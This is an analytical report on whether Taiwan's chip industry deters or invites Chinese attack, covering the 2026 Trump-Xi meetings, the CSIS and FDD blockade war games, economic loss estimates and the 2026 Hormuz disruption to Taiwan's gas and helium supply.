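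The history partly supports him. President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, when Taiwan had no chip industry. But five months earlier, before the Korean War, Truman had announced that the United States would give no military aid to the Chinese forces on the island. American interest in Taiwan has varied with circumstances, though the island's location has not. Still, that interest predates the chip industry, which weakens one of Addison's examples. In 1996, China fired missiles into the strait before Taiwan's presidential election, and President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison took this as a sign that the United States would protect Taiwan's exports, but Clinton had the same reasons to respond as earlier presidents.

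Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that the shield could draw the United States into a war with nuclear-armed China, and argues that chip plants are not worth that risk. TSMC is investing about $250 billion in American factories, which Goldstein thinks may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. His fear makes sense only if the chips can influence American decisions, which Oeuillet denies. Most plausibly, the chips add to an existing American motive to defend Taiwan, though nobody has a good way to measure how much.

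### What the meetings of 2026 changed

President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The talks gave some indication of how firmly America supported Taiwan at a time when the AI industry depended on the island more than ever.

In Beijing, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. After the visit, Trump paused a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, according to AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). In September, Xi asked the United States to "adhere to the correct position of opposing" Taiwanese independence. The word "adhere" attracted attention because it implied that Trump already opposed independence. Taiwan's foreign ministry accused Beijing of distorting the facts.

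The summit produced no formal change on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026) notes that neither government mentioned Taiwan in its closing summary. Trump did not explicitly oppose independence, and American officials said that policy towards Taiwan had not changed. The arms sale was still pending in late September. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) described the visit as a display of personal diplomacy without major public breakthroughs. Beijing had also wanted Washington to ease its chip controls, but less than two months later the United States tightened them.

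Trump was prepared to pause the arms sale while American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on systems full of Taiwanese chips. Dependence on the chips evidently does not determine American policy on Taiwan by itself. These events do not directly test Addison's second claim, however, because pausing an arms sale is different from deciding whether to fight.

### A simple model of the decision

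A small model can show how the two claims fit together. It is a reconstruction: none of the writers discussed here presents the argument in this form, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that Beijing attacks if it expects to gain more than it loses:

*q*V + R > S + *p*W + L

- *q* is the probability that the attack brings Taiwan under Beijing's control, and V is the value of that to Beijing.
- R is the value to Beijing of the damage to its rival, mainly from slower American progress in AI.
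- S is the cost of fighting Taiwan and of sanctions afterwards.
- *p* is the probability that the United States intervenes, and W is the extra cost to China if it does.
- L is what China itself loses when the fabs stop.

The two halves of the shield are separate terms. L represents China's need for the chips, and America's need for them should raise *p*. The product *p*W follows a standard view of deterrence. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, summarizes this view by saying that a deterrent depends on the severity and likelihood of the threatened punishment.

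In the table, *q* is 50% and W is 60 points in every row. V is 100 points except in the last row, where it is 150, and *p* is 50% except in the fourth row, where it is 70%.

| Case | Unification (*q*V) | Rival's loss (R) | War and sanctions (S) | US intervention (*p*W) | Lost chips (L) | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy advanced chips | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 | −20 |
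| Export controls cut China off | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 5 | −5 |
| Beijing also wants to slow American AI | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 | **+5** |
| The same, with US intervention more likely | 50 | 10 | 20 | 42 | 5 | −7 |
| China can buy chips but values unification more | 75 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 | **+5** |

Export controls remove most of China's loss, which shrinks the margin against attacking from 20 points to 5. Once Beijing sees a benefit in depriving the United States of chips, an attack becomes worthwhile. But if the AI boom makes the United States more dependent on Taiwan's chips and therefore more likely to fight, the extra expected cost to China can outweigh the new benefit, as in the fourth row. Much of the disagreement about whether AI endangers or protects Taiwan is about which of these two effects is larger.

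Chips decide the outcome in the first three rows only because the expected value of unification exactly equals the combined costs of war, sanctions and American intervention. If the costs exceeded the value by more than 5 points, China would hold back in all three cases, and if the value exceeded the costs by more than 20, it would attack in all three. The last row shows that a stronger political motive can outweigh the shield even when China can buy all the chips it wants.

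The model also assumes that Beijing loses nothing by holding back. McKinney and Harris point out that it does, and that the loss grows as fewer people in Taiwan see themselves as Chinese and peaceful unification becomes less likely. If Chinese leaders expected to lose more than 5 points by waiting, they would attack even in the second row.

The numbers would be different for a blockade. China would probably lose less than in an invasion and could stop the supply of chips just as well, but it would be less likely to gain control of the island. Slowing American AI would therefore make up a larger share of China's expected gain.

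### The argument that chips make Taiwan a target

Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University give the warning in the third row of the table in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025). They describe the American lead in AI as narrow and largely dependent on chips from Taiwan. The United States keeps the best of these chips from China. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they could try to prevent it by stopping production in Taiwan, while also pursuing unification, which they already want.

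Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's opportunity to harm American AI by attacking Taiwan will shrink. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, even with the fabs and packaging plants TSMC is building in Arizona. After that, an attack would do less harm, so China has an incentive to act earlier. Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to invade. The Communist Party congress in late 2027 may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

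They qualify the warning in several ways. They write that political considerations will matter most to Beijing, and that Chinese leaders may think the excitement about human-level AI is overblown. China seems more interested in using AI in robotics and other industries. Its economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about whether its military is ready.

The argument requires Chinese leaders to believe that AI will soon decide the balance of power, that China cannot catch up by other means and that stopping the fabs would change the outcome. The third belief is uncertain because American companies would keep the chips they already have, so an attack would slow the growth of their computing power without removing their existing lead. Beijing also has less dangerous ways to apply pressure, such as the restrictions it has placed on rare earth exports. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick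 take these restrictions as a sign that Beijing is more willing to escalate, although they expect this leverage to weaken over time.

Hsiao disagrees about what drives Beijing. She argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington much more than for Beijing. Chinese leaders regarded unification as essential to the "great rejuvenation" of their nation long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to it, so their interest in Taiwan does not depend on any economic benefit. She also sees signs that China expects to build its AI industry without TSMC, which would make little sense if it planned to take and use the fabs.

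These signs have accumulated during 2026. In June, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres that would run mostly on domestic chips. In July, *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry was considering a ban on the use of foreign chip manufacturing services. Hsiao names Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that such a ban would affect.

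The ban was only a possibility in July. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on chip design, foundation models, AI agents and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The controls on chip design could have a similar effect to a ban if they stopped designers from sending their files to a foundry abroad. The American rules of November have since stopped many of the orders that a Chinese ban would have covered, so a ban would now affect TSMC less than it would have in the summer.

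China's plans are good evidence against the idea that it would invade to run TSMC's fabs. They are much weaker evidence against Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, which is about denial. A country that has learned to do without TSMC loses less when TSMC stops, which lowers L in the model and weakens the deterrent to an attack. Hsiao's point about motives is a better answer to that argument. If Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons and would want it just as much without an AI race, R is small and the chips have little effect on its decision in either direction.

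China's progress also complicates the idea that Beijing has limited time to act. American dependence on Taiwan should fall as plants open in Arizona, which gives Beijing a reason to act soon. But China's dependence should fall too, so Beijing has a reason to wait until it can more easily do without Taiwan's chips. Chinese models have also come closer to American ones. Hsiao reports that the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alarmed Washington and Wall Street in July. Beijing has less need for a desperate move while its companies are catching up, though it could become more worried if the gap widened again.

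Beijing's public statements fit Hsiao's account better. At both meetings, Xi presented Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and as a condition for good relations with the United States. Chinese state media discuss the chips mainly as an example of Taiwan's subservience to Washington. In June 2026, as Taipei considered a wider ban on AI chip sales to the mainland, Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) quoted an expert who called the industry a "certificate of loyalty" to the United States and warned that Taiwan would become a "hollowed-out island". Such statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private, because Beijing would have no reason to reveal either a plan to attack the chip supply or a fear of losing it.

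### Threatening to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris accept that the silicon shield may not be enough by itself and propose to strengthen it by making Taiwan worthless to an invader. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb about whether any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. Because they think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, they want to deter Beijing with the consequences of a victory. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and thought American and Japanese forces would need 24 hours to respond.

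The plan centres on a threat to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. Destroying them would halt China's high-technology industries during the war, and the economic damage would last for years afterwards. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on growth and stability, so McKinney and Harris expect it to take the threat seriously. The United States and its allies would also prepare to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and plan sanctions on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris even suggest that Taiwan could aim missiles at chip factories on the mainland.

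Such a threat is hard to make credible. Once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan's leaders would have to decide whether to destroy the country's most valuable industry when its people would still have to live there. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would begin the destruction automatically once an invasion was confirmed, along with public commitments that would be hard to retract. They cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany invaded. The precedent gives the idea some support, but Germany could buy Swedish ore for most of the war, so it had another reason not to invade.

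McKinney and Harris combine the threat with reassurance, because China may attack whatever the consequences if it expects to lose Taiwan forever. Under their proposal, the United States would state clearly that it does not support independence, while continuing to oppose any use of force. They cite Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, in 1975 that unification could wait a hundred years. Mao said he would not want Taiwan at that moment because it was "not wantable". McKinney and Harris hope to keep Taiwan unattractive to China, although they concede that none of their proposed punishments would be enough by itself.

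Eric Chan disagreed with the plan on many points shortly after it appeared, according to the US Army War College's *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2*. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so destroying TSMC would weaken the island's defence. It recommends an embargo on chip sales to China as a more effective way to make Beijing fear losing the technology.

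Events since 2021 have undermined both proposals. The United States already denies China most advanced chips, so it cannot impose that embargo again as punishment for an invasion. Destroying the fabs would now harm America's AI industry more than China's. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right about Beijing's possible motives, Taiwan would be threatening to do what an attacker wanted. The plan to destroy the fabs still makes sense against an invader who hopes to capture them in working order, and it would still deprive China of many ordinary chips.

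### Why decades of peace do not settle the question

Supporters of the shield argument sometimes treat the fact that China has not attacked Taiwan in the quarter-century since Addison described the shield as proof that it works, but China had other reasons for restraint, any of which might have been enough. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, call the earlier peace overdetermined. For most of this period China could not have conquered the island quickly and decisively. It also had to expect war with a much stronger American military, and until recently its leaders could hope that Taiwan would eventually agree to unification.

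China also refrained from invading for decades before Taiwan had a chip industry worth protecting. TSMC opened in 1987, almost 40 years after the Communists won the civil war on the mainland. Factors unrelated to chips prevented an invasion during that time, and some of them may still be preventing one.

The peace from 2000 to 2026 is weak evidence for the silicon shield if China had other strong reasons for restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of peace over that period was 98% if chips deterred China and 95% if they did not. Someone who had given the theory a 50% chance at the start should now give it about 51%.

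A better test would be a change in the chip trade while everything else stayed the same. The export controls that began in 2022 come closest, because they reduced China's stake in TSMC within a few years. If that stake had been restraining Beijing, Beijing should have become more aggressive afterwards. But China's military power, Taiwanese opinion and American politics were changing at the same time. In 2021, before the controls began, McKinney and Harris attributed Beijing's growing assertiveness to the military balance and to Taiwan's drift away from the mainland. Those two causes could also explain any increase in pressure since then, whether or not China's stake in TSMC had been a restraint.

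## War games, economic models and forecasts of a Taiwan crisis

The long peace provides little evidence of what would happen if China did act, so researchers have tried to simulate it. The most detailed public study, *Lights Out?* by Cancian and Heginbotham, published by CSIS in July 2025, reports the results of 26 war games about a blockade in 2028. The games tracked how much fuel reached Taiwan each week and how much electricity the island could still generate, which largely determines how long the fabs could keep running.

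### How a quarantine or blockade could begin

All the games start with China announcing an exclusion zone around Taiwan and ordering ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Its coast guard and maritime militia, a force of nominally civilian vessels, board and seize a few ships that refuse. Commercial traffic to Taiwan then stops almost completely. China might cut off most trade this way without sinking any ships, because the shipping experts the CSIS team interviewed all expected shipping lines to obey the notice. Almost all charters also contain a clause that cancels insurance in the affected area if any two permanent members of the UN Security Council go to war.

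Beijing would probably avoid the word "blockade". At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that China could present even a heavily militarised operation as a quarantine, a domestic matter rather than an act of war. He said one possible pretext was alleged violations of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. Under American naval doctrine, a quarantine is selective, whereas a blockade must apply to ships of every country. China would likely cite the precedent of 1962, when President Kennedy used a quarantine to stop offensive weapons from reaching Cuba.

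A selective operation could also change who gets Taiwan's chips. In the mildest CSIS scenario, Taiwan and the mainland trade normally while China seizes ships from elsewhere. Trade experts told CSIS that China would have good reason to allow this trade, because its factories turn Taiwanese chips into far more valuable products. American export rules would still bar TSMC from selling China the most advanced chips. But China could keep receiving ordinary chips without capturing any fabs, while other buyers worried about their supply.

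The legal label would also affect the response. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities argued at the launch that the United States has less at stake in a blockade than in an invasion, because its ships could still reach Japan and South Korea. She also expected public attention to fade after a week or so. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute thought China would gain an early advantage while Washington debated whether an act of war had taken place. Heginbotham noticed that every US team that was free to choose was reluctant to escalate, and he wondered whether real leaders would be slower to fight over a blockade than over an invasion. If so, Addison's prediction that America would intervene to protect its chip supply is weakest for a blockade, which could interrupt that supply with the least fighting.

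### How the CSIS games worked

The team defined four levels of escalation for each side:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board ships without opening fire | Taiwan's forces stay in or near their own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that board or attack merchant ships |
| 3 | Missiles, aircraft and warships attack merchant ships and escorts at sea | US forces join the fighting inside the exclusion zone |
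| 4 | China also strikes Taiwan, US forces and possibly Japan | The United States also strikes outside the zone, including the Chinese mainland |

In 21 of the games, each side had to stay at a fixed level of escalation for 20 weekly turns. CSIS staff played these because they knew the rules well enough to get through 20 weeks in a day. Another 50 people, including retired generals and former officials, played five games in which the teams could escalate or negotiate as they liked. These lasted only three to five simulated weeks.

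Three sets of rules, which the team calls modules, determined the result of each turn:

- **Ships available.** The first module counted the merchant ships and crews that Taiwan and the United States could assemble. It assumed that half of Taiwanese sailors and a tenth of foreign ones on Taiwanese-owned ships would agree to run the blockade. Taiwan had only two tankers of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), although it could buy more.
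- **Cargo that gets through.** The second module simulated the search for ships and the fighting. Many of its rules were probabilities. An interceptor fired by a US destroyer, for instance, had a 70% chance of stopping an older cruise missile, so a missile facing two interceptors had a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, chance of getting past both.
- **Effect on Taiwan.** The third module added each week's deliveries to the island's fuel stocks and subtracted what it used. Once a fuel ran out, power stations could burn only what had arrived that week. The module then divided the electricity among homes, services and different industries.

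The team did not declare winners, because a blockade succeeds if its target gives in, and nobody knows how much hardship Taiwan would accept. Malta held out through years of siege in the Second World War, but other places might give in.

### How long Taiwan could keep the lights on

Natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted about seven weeks and oil about 20, according to the study's summary. The team also worked out week by week what would happen if nothing at all reached the island, and in that calculation coal lasted until week 9:

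| Week | Fuel situation | Electricity compared with normal | Chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Taiwan uses its stocks | Close to 100% | Continues |
| 3 | Gas runs out | 73% | Continues; other manufacturing falls by half |
| 9 | Coal runs out | 24% | Stops almost entirely |
| 21 | Oil runs out | 17% | None |

Cancian rounded the week 9 figure to 20% at the launch. The loss of oil makes little further difference because Taiwan uses only about 1% of its oil to generate electricity. Food is a smaller problem than fuel because Taiwan could feed its people for about nine months.

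These figures may be too optimistic because they assume that Taiwan's last nuclear power plant is still running. It closed in May 2025, as the team was finishing its work. The team also tested a version with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, and Taiwan has since moved some way towards that mix. In that version, electricity supply fell to 18% of the island's needs by week 8, compared with 75% in the others. In the team's tests, two extra weeks of fuel, combined with rationing plans made in advance, delayed the worst effects by about three weeks.

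Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) emphasised that electricity might fall to 20% of its normal level. In the study, that sentence describes an island supplied only by air. The result was far better in many of the games, and it depended mainly on whether American forces took part and whether China bombed the power system:

| China's action | Response | Ships | Electricity |
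|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding | Taiwan stays in its own waters | 13% get through | Falls in steps as stocks run out |
| Boarding | Taiwan's military fights | Seizures end by week 3 | Lowest point 61%; conditions normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan stays in its own waters | About half lost on each trip | About 30% from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's military fights | Hundreds lost | About a third by week 10 |
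| Submarines and mines | US forces join | Very few lost | 100% from week 7 |
| Attacks at sea with all weapons | US forces join, inside the zone only | 11% of sailings lost | 100% again by week 13 |
| Wider war, including Taiwan's grid | US forces join, inside the zone only | Cargo returns to normal by week 11 | Zero in week 5, then at most 10% |
| Wider war, including Taiwan's grid | US forces also strike the mainland | 5% of sailings lost | Lowest point 13%; still below normal in week 20 |

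Taiwan's military could defeat China's coast guard and militia, but it could not protect shipping from submarines because it had too few ships and aircraft that could hunt them. Sending arms without troops, as the United States has done for Ukraine, made little difference. Even when Taiwan received US arms and fought as hard as it could, submarines and mines destroyed 40% of inbound ships.

In the game where electricity fell to zero, plenty of fuel was arriving, but bombing had left the power stations and transformers unable to use it. The team replayed that game assuming that a strengthened grid would suffer half as much damage and that Taiwan could repair it twice as fast. Electricity then never fell below 47% and returned to 100% by week 20. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* predicts that China would bombard Taiwan's stockpiles in the most likely blockade scenarios, so the games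 without strikes on the island may understate the damage.

### A convoy game in detail

At the launch, the team used one game to explain its method. Both sides were at level 3, so they fought in international waters but left each other's territory alone. Foreign ships unloaded their cargo in Japan. American and Taiwanese ships then carried it south along the islands, staying in Japanese waters, where China would not attack. From Yonaguni, the last island, they crossed about 100 kilometres of open sea to Taiwan. The crossing took around five hours, and China could fire up to 200 missiles at each convoy.

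The first convoy consisted of five merchant ships and lost all of them. The second lost eight of its 31 ships. Electricity fell as low as 35% of its normal level, in a week when no convoy sailed. After that, more ships became available and China gradually lost its ability to stop them. Its submarines had to travel some 400 kilometres to reach the convoys, and American submarines and aircraft hunted them on the way. By the end of the game, China had lost all 40 of its operational submarines. Taiwan's economy was back to normal by week 13.

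The recovery came with heavy losses. About 200 of the 1,884 merchant sailings ended with the ship sunk or ruined. The United States lost 25 warships and 206 fighter aircraft, and China lost 684 fighters. Both governments would have been under strong pressure to change their rules of engagement, because American commanders would want to hit missile launchers on the mainland and Chinese commanders would want to hit the airfields in Japan.

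Different assumptions also changed the result. With better Chinese missiles, electricity fell to about 60% and stayed near that level until the game ended. When Japan refused to let convoys use its ports, the ships had to come from Guam and Australia, and there were not enough LNG tankers for the longer trip. But when Taiwan had arranged in advance to take over Taiwanese-owned ships, the blockade barely affected its economy.

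### What the power levels mean for chipmaking

The games treated chipmaking mainly as a user of electricity and did not model individual fabs, yields or stocks of chemicals. The rules gave chipmaking priority over most other industry because of its value. When total electricity fell to 40% of normal, the electronics industry, including chipmaking, lost 44% of its supply so that homes could keep a minimum. At 20%, it received 8% of its usual electricity, and nearly all production stopped.

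Under these rules, the fabs would have kept most of their power in many of the games with American intervention. At the low point of the convoy game, they would have had somewhat less than half. Output could fall by more than the power supply, since a fab needs electricity for air filtering and cooling even when it processes few wafers, so TSMC might do better to close some fabs and run others at full power. It would also need power for the packaging plants.

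Cancian and Heginbotham say that chipmaking could continue if the fabs had priority for power and water, if aircraft could still carry chips out, and if military aircraft, or civilian aircraft with permission, brought in certain hazardous chemicals and gases. Chips and their raw materials are light enough to transport by air, so these shipments might continue under a quarantine that affected only ships. A war that closed Taiwan's airports would stop them, even if the power stations had plenty of fuel.

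A long blockade would also interrupt chips already in production. Accelerators ship roughly 16 weeks after fabrication, but if nothing reached the island, power for chipmaking would run out around week 9. Most wafers that entered a fab on the first day of such a blockade would probably never become finished accelerators unless power returned in time.

### Slow pressure without a declared blockade

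The CSIS games are mainly about force at sea. In the summer of 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, worked with a centre at National Chengchi University in Taipei to test a slower form of pressure. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen, 2025) describes the exercise, called Energy Siege. Five teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan, and a group of other partners. The teams discussed three scenarios and did not use detailed rules for combat or fuel.

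In the opening scenario, China quietly persuaded Qatar to delay gas deliveries, hacked the control systems of Taiwan's grid and spread rumours of blackouts. Coast guard patrols gradually turned into an unannounced energy quarantine. No other government directly challenged Beijing. The American team offered replacement gas, but wanted Taiwanese investment in the United States in return. The Taiwan team hinted to major customers that continued pressure could cause chip shortages, and the China team saw a chance to portray this warning as economic hostage-taking.

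In the next scenario, China tightened the quarantine and the United States responded with naval escorts. Taiwan's authorities asked for electricity generation to be halved and gave priority to homes and essential services. The players representing Taiwan's energy sector prepared to shut down export industries by day 7. Participants thought the escorts were feasible and would probably disrupt China's campaign, though a collision at sea could easily have caused a larger crisis.

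The final scenario started where the first one ended and assumed that Washington refused to send escorts. Taiwan's coast guard tried to keep a route open for up to two coal ships and one gas tanker a day, and the government prepared to cut industrial power by at least 5% if that failed. By the end, Taiwan was rationing energy and China still had the advantage. Some participants thought Washington might negotiate with Beijing, without Taipei, for gas to keep the chip industry running.

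The two studies make very different assumptions about how quickly the fabs would lose power. In the CSIS rules, chipmaking keeps its priority until electricity shortages threaten people's health and safety. The FDD players were ready to sacrifice exports within a week, though representatives of the chip industry warned them about the long-term damage. FDD also expects a near-total loss of gas to cut grid capacity by 50%, whereas electricity in the CSIS calculation falls only to 73% when gas runs out. The CSIS rule that lets power stations take coal from other industries may explain part of the gap. If Taiwan made the same choice as the FDD players, the world could lose many of its chips while the island still had weeks of coal.

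That decision would also affect whether other countries stepped in. The FDD participants thought a cut in chip production was the most likely trigger for wider intervention. That would give Taiwan's government a reason to protect homes first, in addition to its duty to its own people. But the participants also worried that closing the industry would frighten investors and show Beijing that the pressure was working.

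### What a crisis would cost the world

Bloomberg Economics published the best-known recent estimate in February 2026, modelling five scenarios that range from war to reconciliation between Taiwan and China. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output, according to the version in Insurance Journal (2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives the losses by country as 40% of output in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States.

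Estimates for a blockade are lower. In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group studied a hypothetical blockade without lethal force. Cancian and Heginbotham summarise its result as a loss of about $2 trillion in a year, which Rhodium considered a minimum. They also cite a 2024 Bloomberg estimate for a blockade that the United States answers with sanctions.

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss in the first year | Share of world output |
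|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade without lethal force | About $2 trillion | About 2% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade and US sanctions | $5 trillion | About 4% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the US and China | $10.6 trillion | 9.6% |

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) quotes a slightly higher Bloomberg figure of 5% for an air and sea blockade. Cancian and Heginbotham extrapolate from an older RAND Corporation study to estimate as much as 15% for a severe, year-long war.

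Chips account for a large part of these losses. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* explains the method behind an earlier version of Bloomberg's model, from January 2024. Bloomberg's economists assumed that factories would cut production in line with the shortage of chips. Output of smartphones and other advanced electronics would fall by 60% in a blockade and by 85% in a war, when South Korean chips would also become scarce. The economists also modelled financial panic as a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing.

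A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the direct effect of the missing chips. Industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.6% of world economic output, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. If all of them, not just advanced electronics, lost 85% of their production in a war, the world would lose 0.85 × 5.6%, or about 4.8% of its output. That is half of the total loss in Bloomberg's war scenario. The same calculation for a blockade gives 3.4%, or about two-thirds of the 5% that Chatham House quotes. The true direct share should be smaller, since makers of simpler products would probably lose less, but the calculation leaves out the suppliers and customers of the factories that stop.

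Rhodium instead measured the dependence on chips by revenue, estimating that companies using Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion a year, before any wider effects. This estimate is not directly comparable with a fall in world output, because revenue counts the same component each time one company sells it to another. Rhodium also relied on the 2019 figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity.

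All these estimates depend on how quickly companies would use up their stocks or could find other chips, which Bloomberg's economists called a key uncertainty. In April 2026, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted oil and gas supplies, Chatham House argued that chips are harder to stockpile and replace than oil. It said a manufacturer that changes chips may have to rewrite its software and have its product recertified.

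The models also capture little of the effect on AI. They measure lost output in one year, but a shortage of accelerators would do much of its damage later. American output falls by a smaller percentage than Chinese output in Bloomberg's war scenario, but these figures don't include any advantage Beijing might see in slowing American AI.

### Why the games cannot say how likely a crisis is

Two of the five free games in the CSIS study ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam. The games can't give a reliable estimate of the chance that a blockade would cause such a war. Even if the five were a random sample of real crises, a standard 95% confidence interval around the observed 40% would run from about 5% to 85%.

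The games were also not a random sample, because nobody from China took part and the organisers told players to make the most effective moves they could rather than predict what real governments would do. The rules excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist. The endings also depended on who was playing. One game was heading towards a deal in which Taiwan's president would resign and American forces would leave, and another ended with China and Japan jointly escorting ships to Taiwan. When Taiwanese citizens played the Taiwan team, they refused to discuss concessions.

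The 21 fixed games are even weaker evidence about likelihood, because the team chose them to cover the combinations it found most interesting. Every game began after China had decided on a blockade, and the study does not estimate how likely that decision is. Still, the finding that electricity usually recovers with American escorts and collapses without them is useful whether the chance of a blockade is 1% or 50%.

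Expert surveys address the likelihood of a conflict more directly, but they are easy to misread. Cancian and Heginbotham cite an Atlantic Council survey in which 65% of experts expected a conflict over Taiwan within 10 years. That figure is the share of experts who expected a conflict, not the probability of one, and each of them could have thought the chance was only slightly above half. A 65% probability over 10 years would amount to about 10% a year if the risk was the same every year.

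In a 2024 CSIS survey, 89% of 35 Taiwanese experts and 64% of 52 American experts thought China was likely or very likely to use a blockade if it tried to force unification in the next five years. The question was only about the method, so an expert could believe that China will almost certainly leave Taiwan alone and still choose "very likely".

American officials have mostly talked about what China is able to do. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of US forces in the region, warned that the threat of an invasion could become real within six years. Xi's order for China's military to be ready by 2027 also concerns capability. General Mike Minihan of the US Air Force went further, writing in a memo leaked in January 2023 that he had a gut feeling the United States would fight China in 2025. No war between them took place that year. Swift thinks 2027 has received too much attention,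 since a crisis could come earlier or later.

Bloomberg Economics wrote in February 2026 that war did not appear imminent. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies no longer considers the Asia-Pacific to be fully at peace. Neither statement gives a probability. Lonnie Henley, a former US defence intelligence officer, doubts that trying to predict the date of an attack is the right approach. He expects China to hold back as long as it believes it can achieve unification without war, and to attack despite the consequences if it stops believing that.

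In judging the risk to the chip supply, the wording of a forecast question matters as much as the probability forecasters give. A question about whether China will invade Taiwan would resolve "no" if China imposed an energy quarantine instead, even if the quarantine shut down every fab on the island. A question about any Chinese interference with shipping would resolve "yes" after a brief inspection that delayed no chips. The risk to the supply is the sum, over every kind of crisis, of the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it would stop the fabs or the flights that carry their chips. War games help estimate the second chance, but estimates of the first have to come from people who study Beijing's intentions.

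## What real disruptions have shown

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz meant that Taiwan's largest supplier of natural gas could ship almost nothing for much of 2026, yet TSMC's fabs kept running. This is the closest real test of the fuel shortages in the CSIS games, although it was much milder than a blockade. Earthquakes show how quickly damaged fabs recover, and Chinese military exercises show how much disruption shipping can absorb. A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows what can happen when a government takes legal control of a chip company.

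### Taiwan's dependence on the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, on 4 March and struck energy plants around the Gulf, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan and South Korea Safeguard Semiconductor Supply Chains Amid US-Iranian Tensions*. Iran's targets included Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) export hub.

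*Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) reports that LNG supplied nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 and that 34% of that LNG came from Qatar, so Qatari gas generated about 16% of the island's power. Taiwan had been moving more of its imports to long-term contracts to protect itself from price swings, and in 2024 it signed a 27-year contract with the state company QatarEnergy. The attacks destroyed about 17% of Qatar's export capacity, and the closure of the strait held back most of the rest. After the attacks, QatarEnergy declared force majeure for up to five years on some of its long-term contracts, which excuses it from delivering.

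Taiwan depended even more heavily on Qatar for helium, which fabs use for cooling and to detect leaks. No substitute is available on a large scale. In 2025, Qatar supplied about 86% of Taiwan's helium imports, China 5% and the United States 4%.

Sources disagree about how much helium the attacks cut off. The Global Taiwan Institute puts the loss at about 14% of the world's supply, whereas Simorre writes that the damage cut Qatar's own exports by 14%. Simorre is probably right, since that account cites QatarEnergy's statement. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, so the damage alone removed only about 5% of world supply. But as long as ships could not leave the Gulf, the shortfall could approach the full third.

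Many observers expected the chip industry to suffer. In mid-March, Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Taiwan would struggle to get enough gas and helium unless the war ended quickly and the strait reopened.

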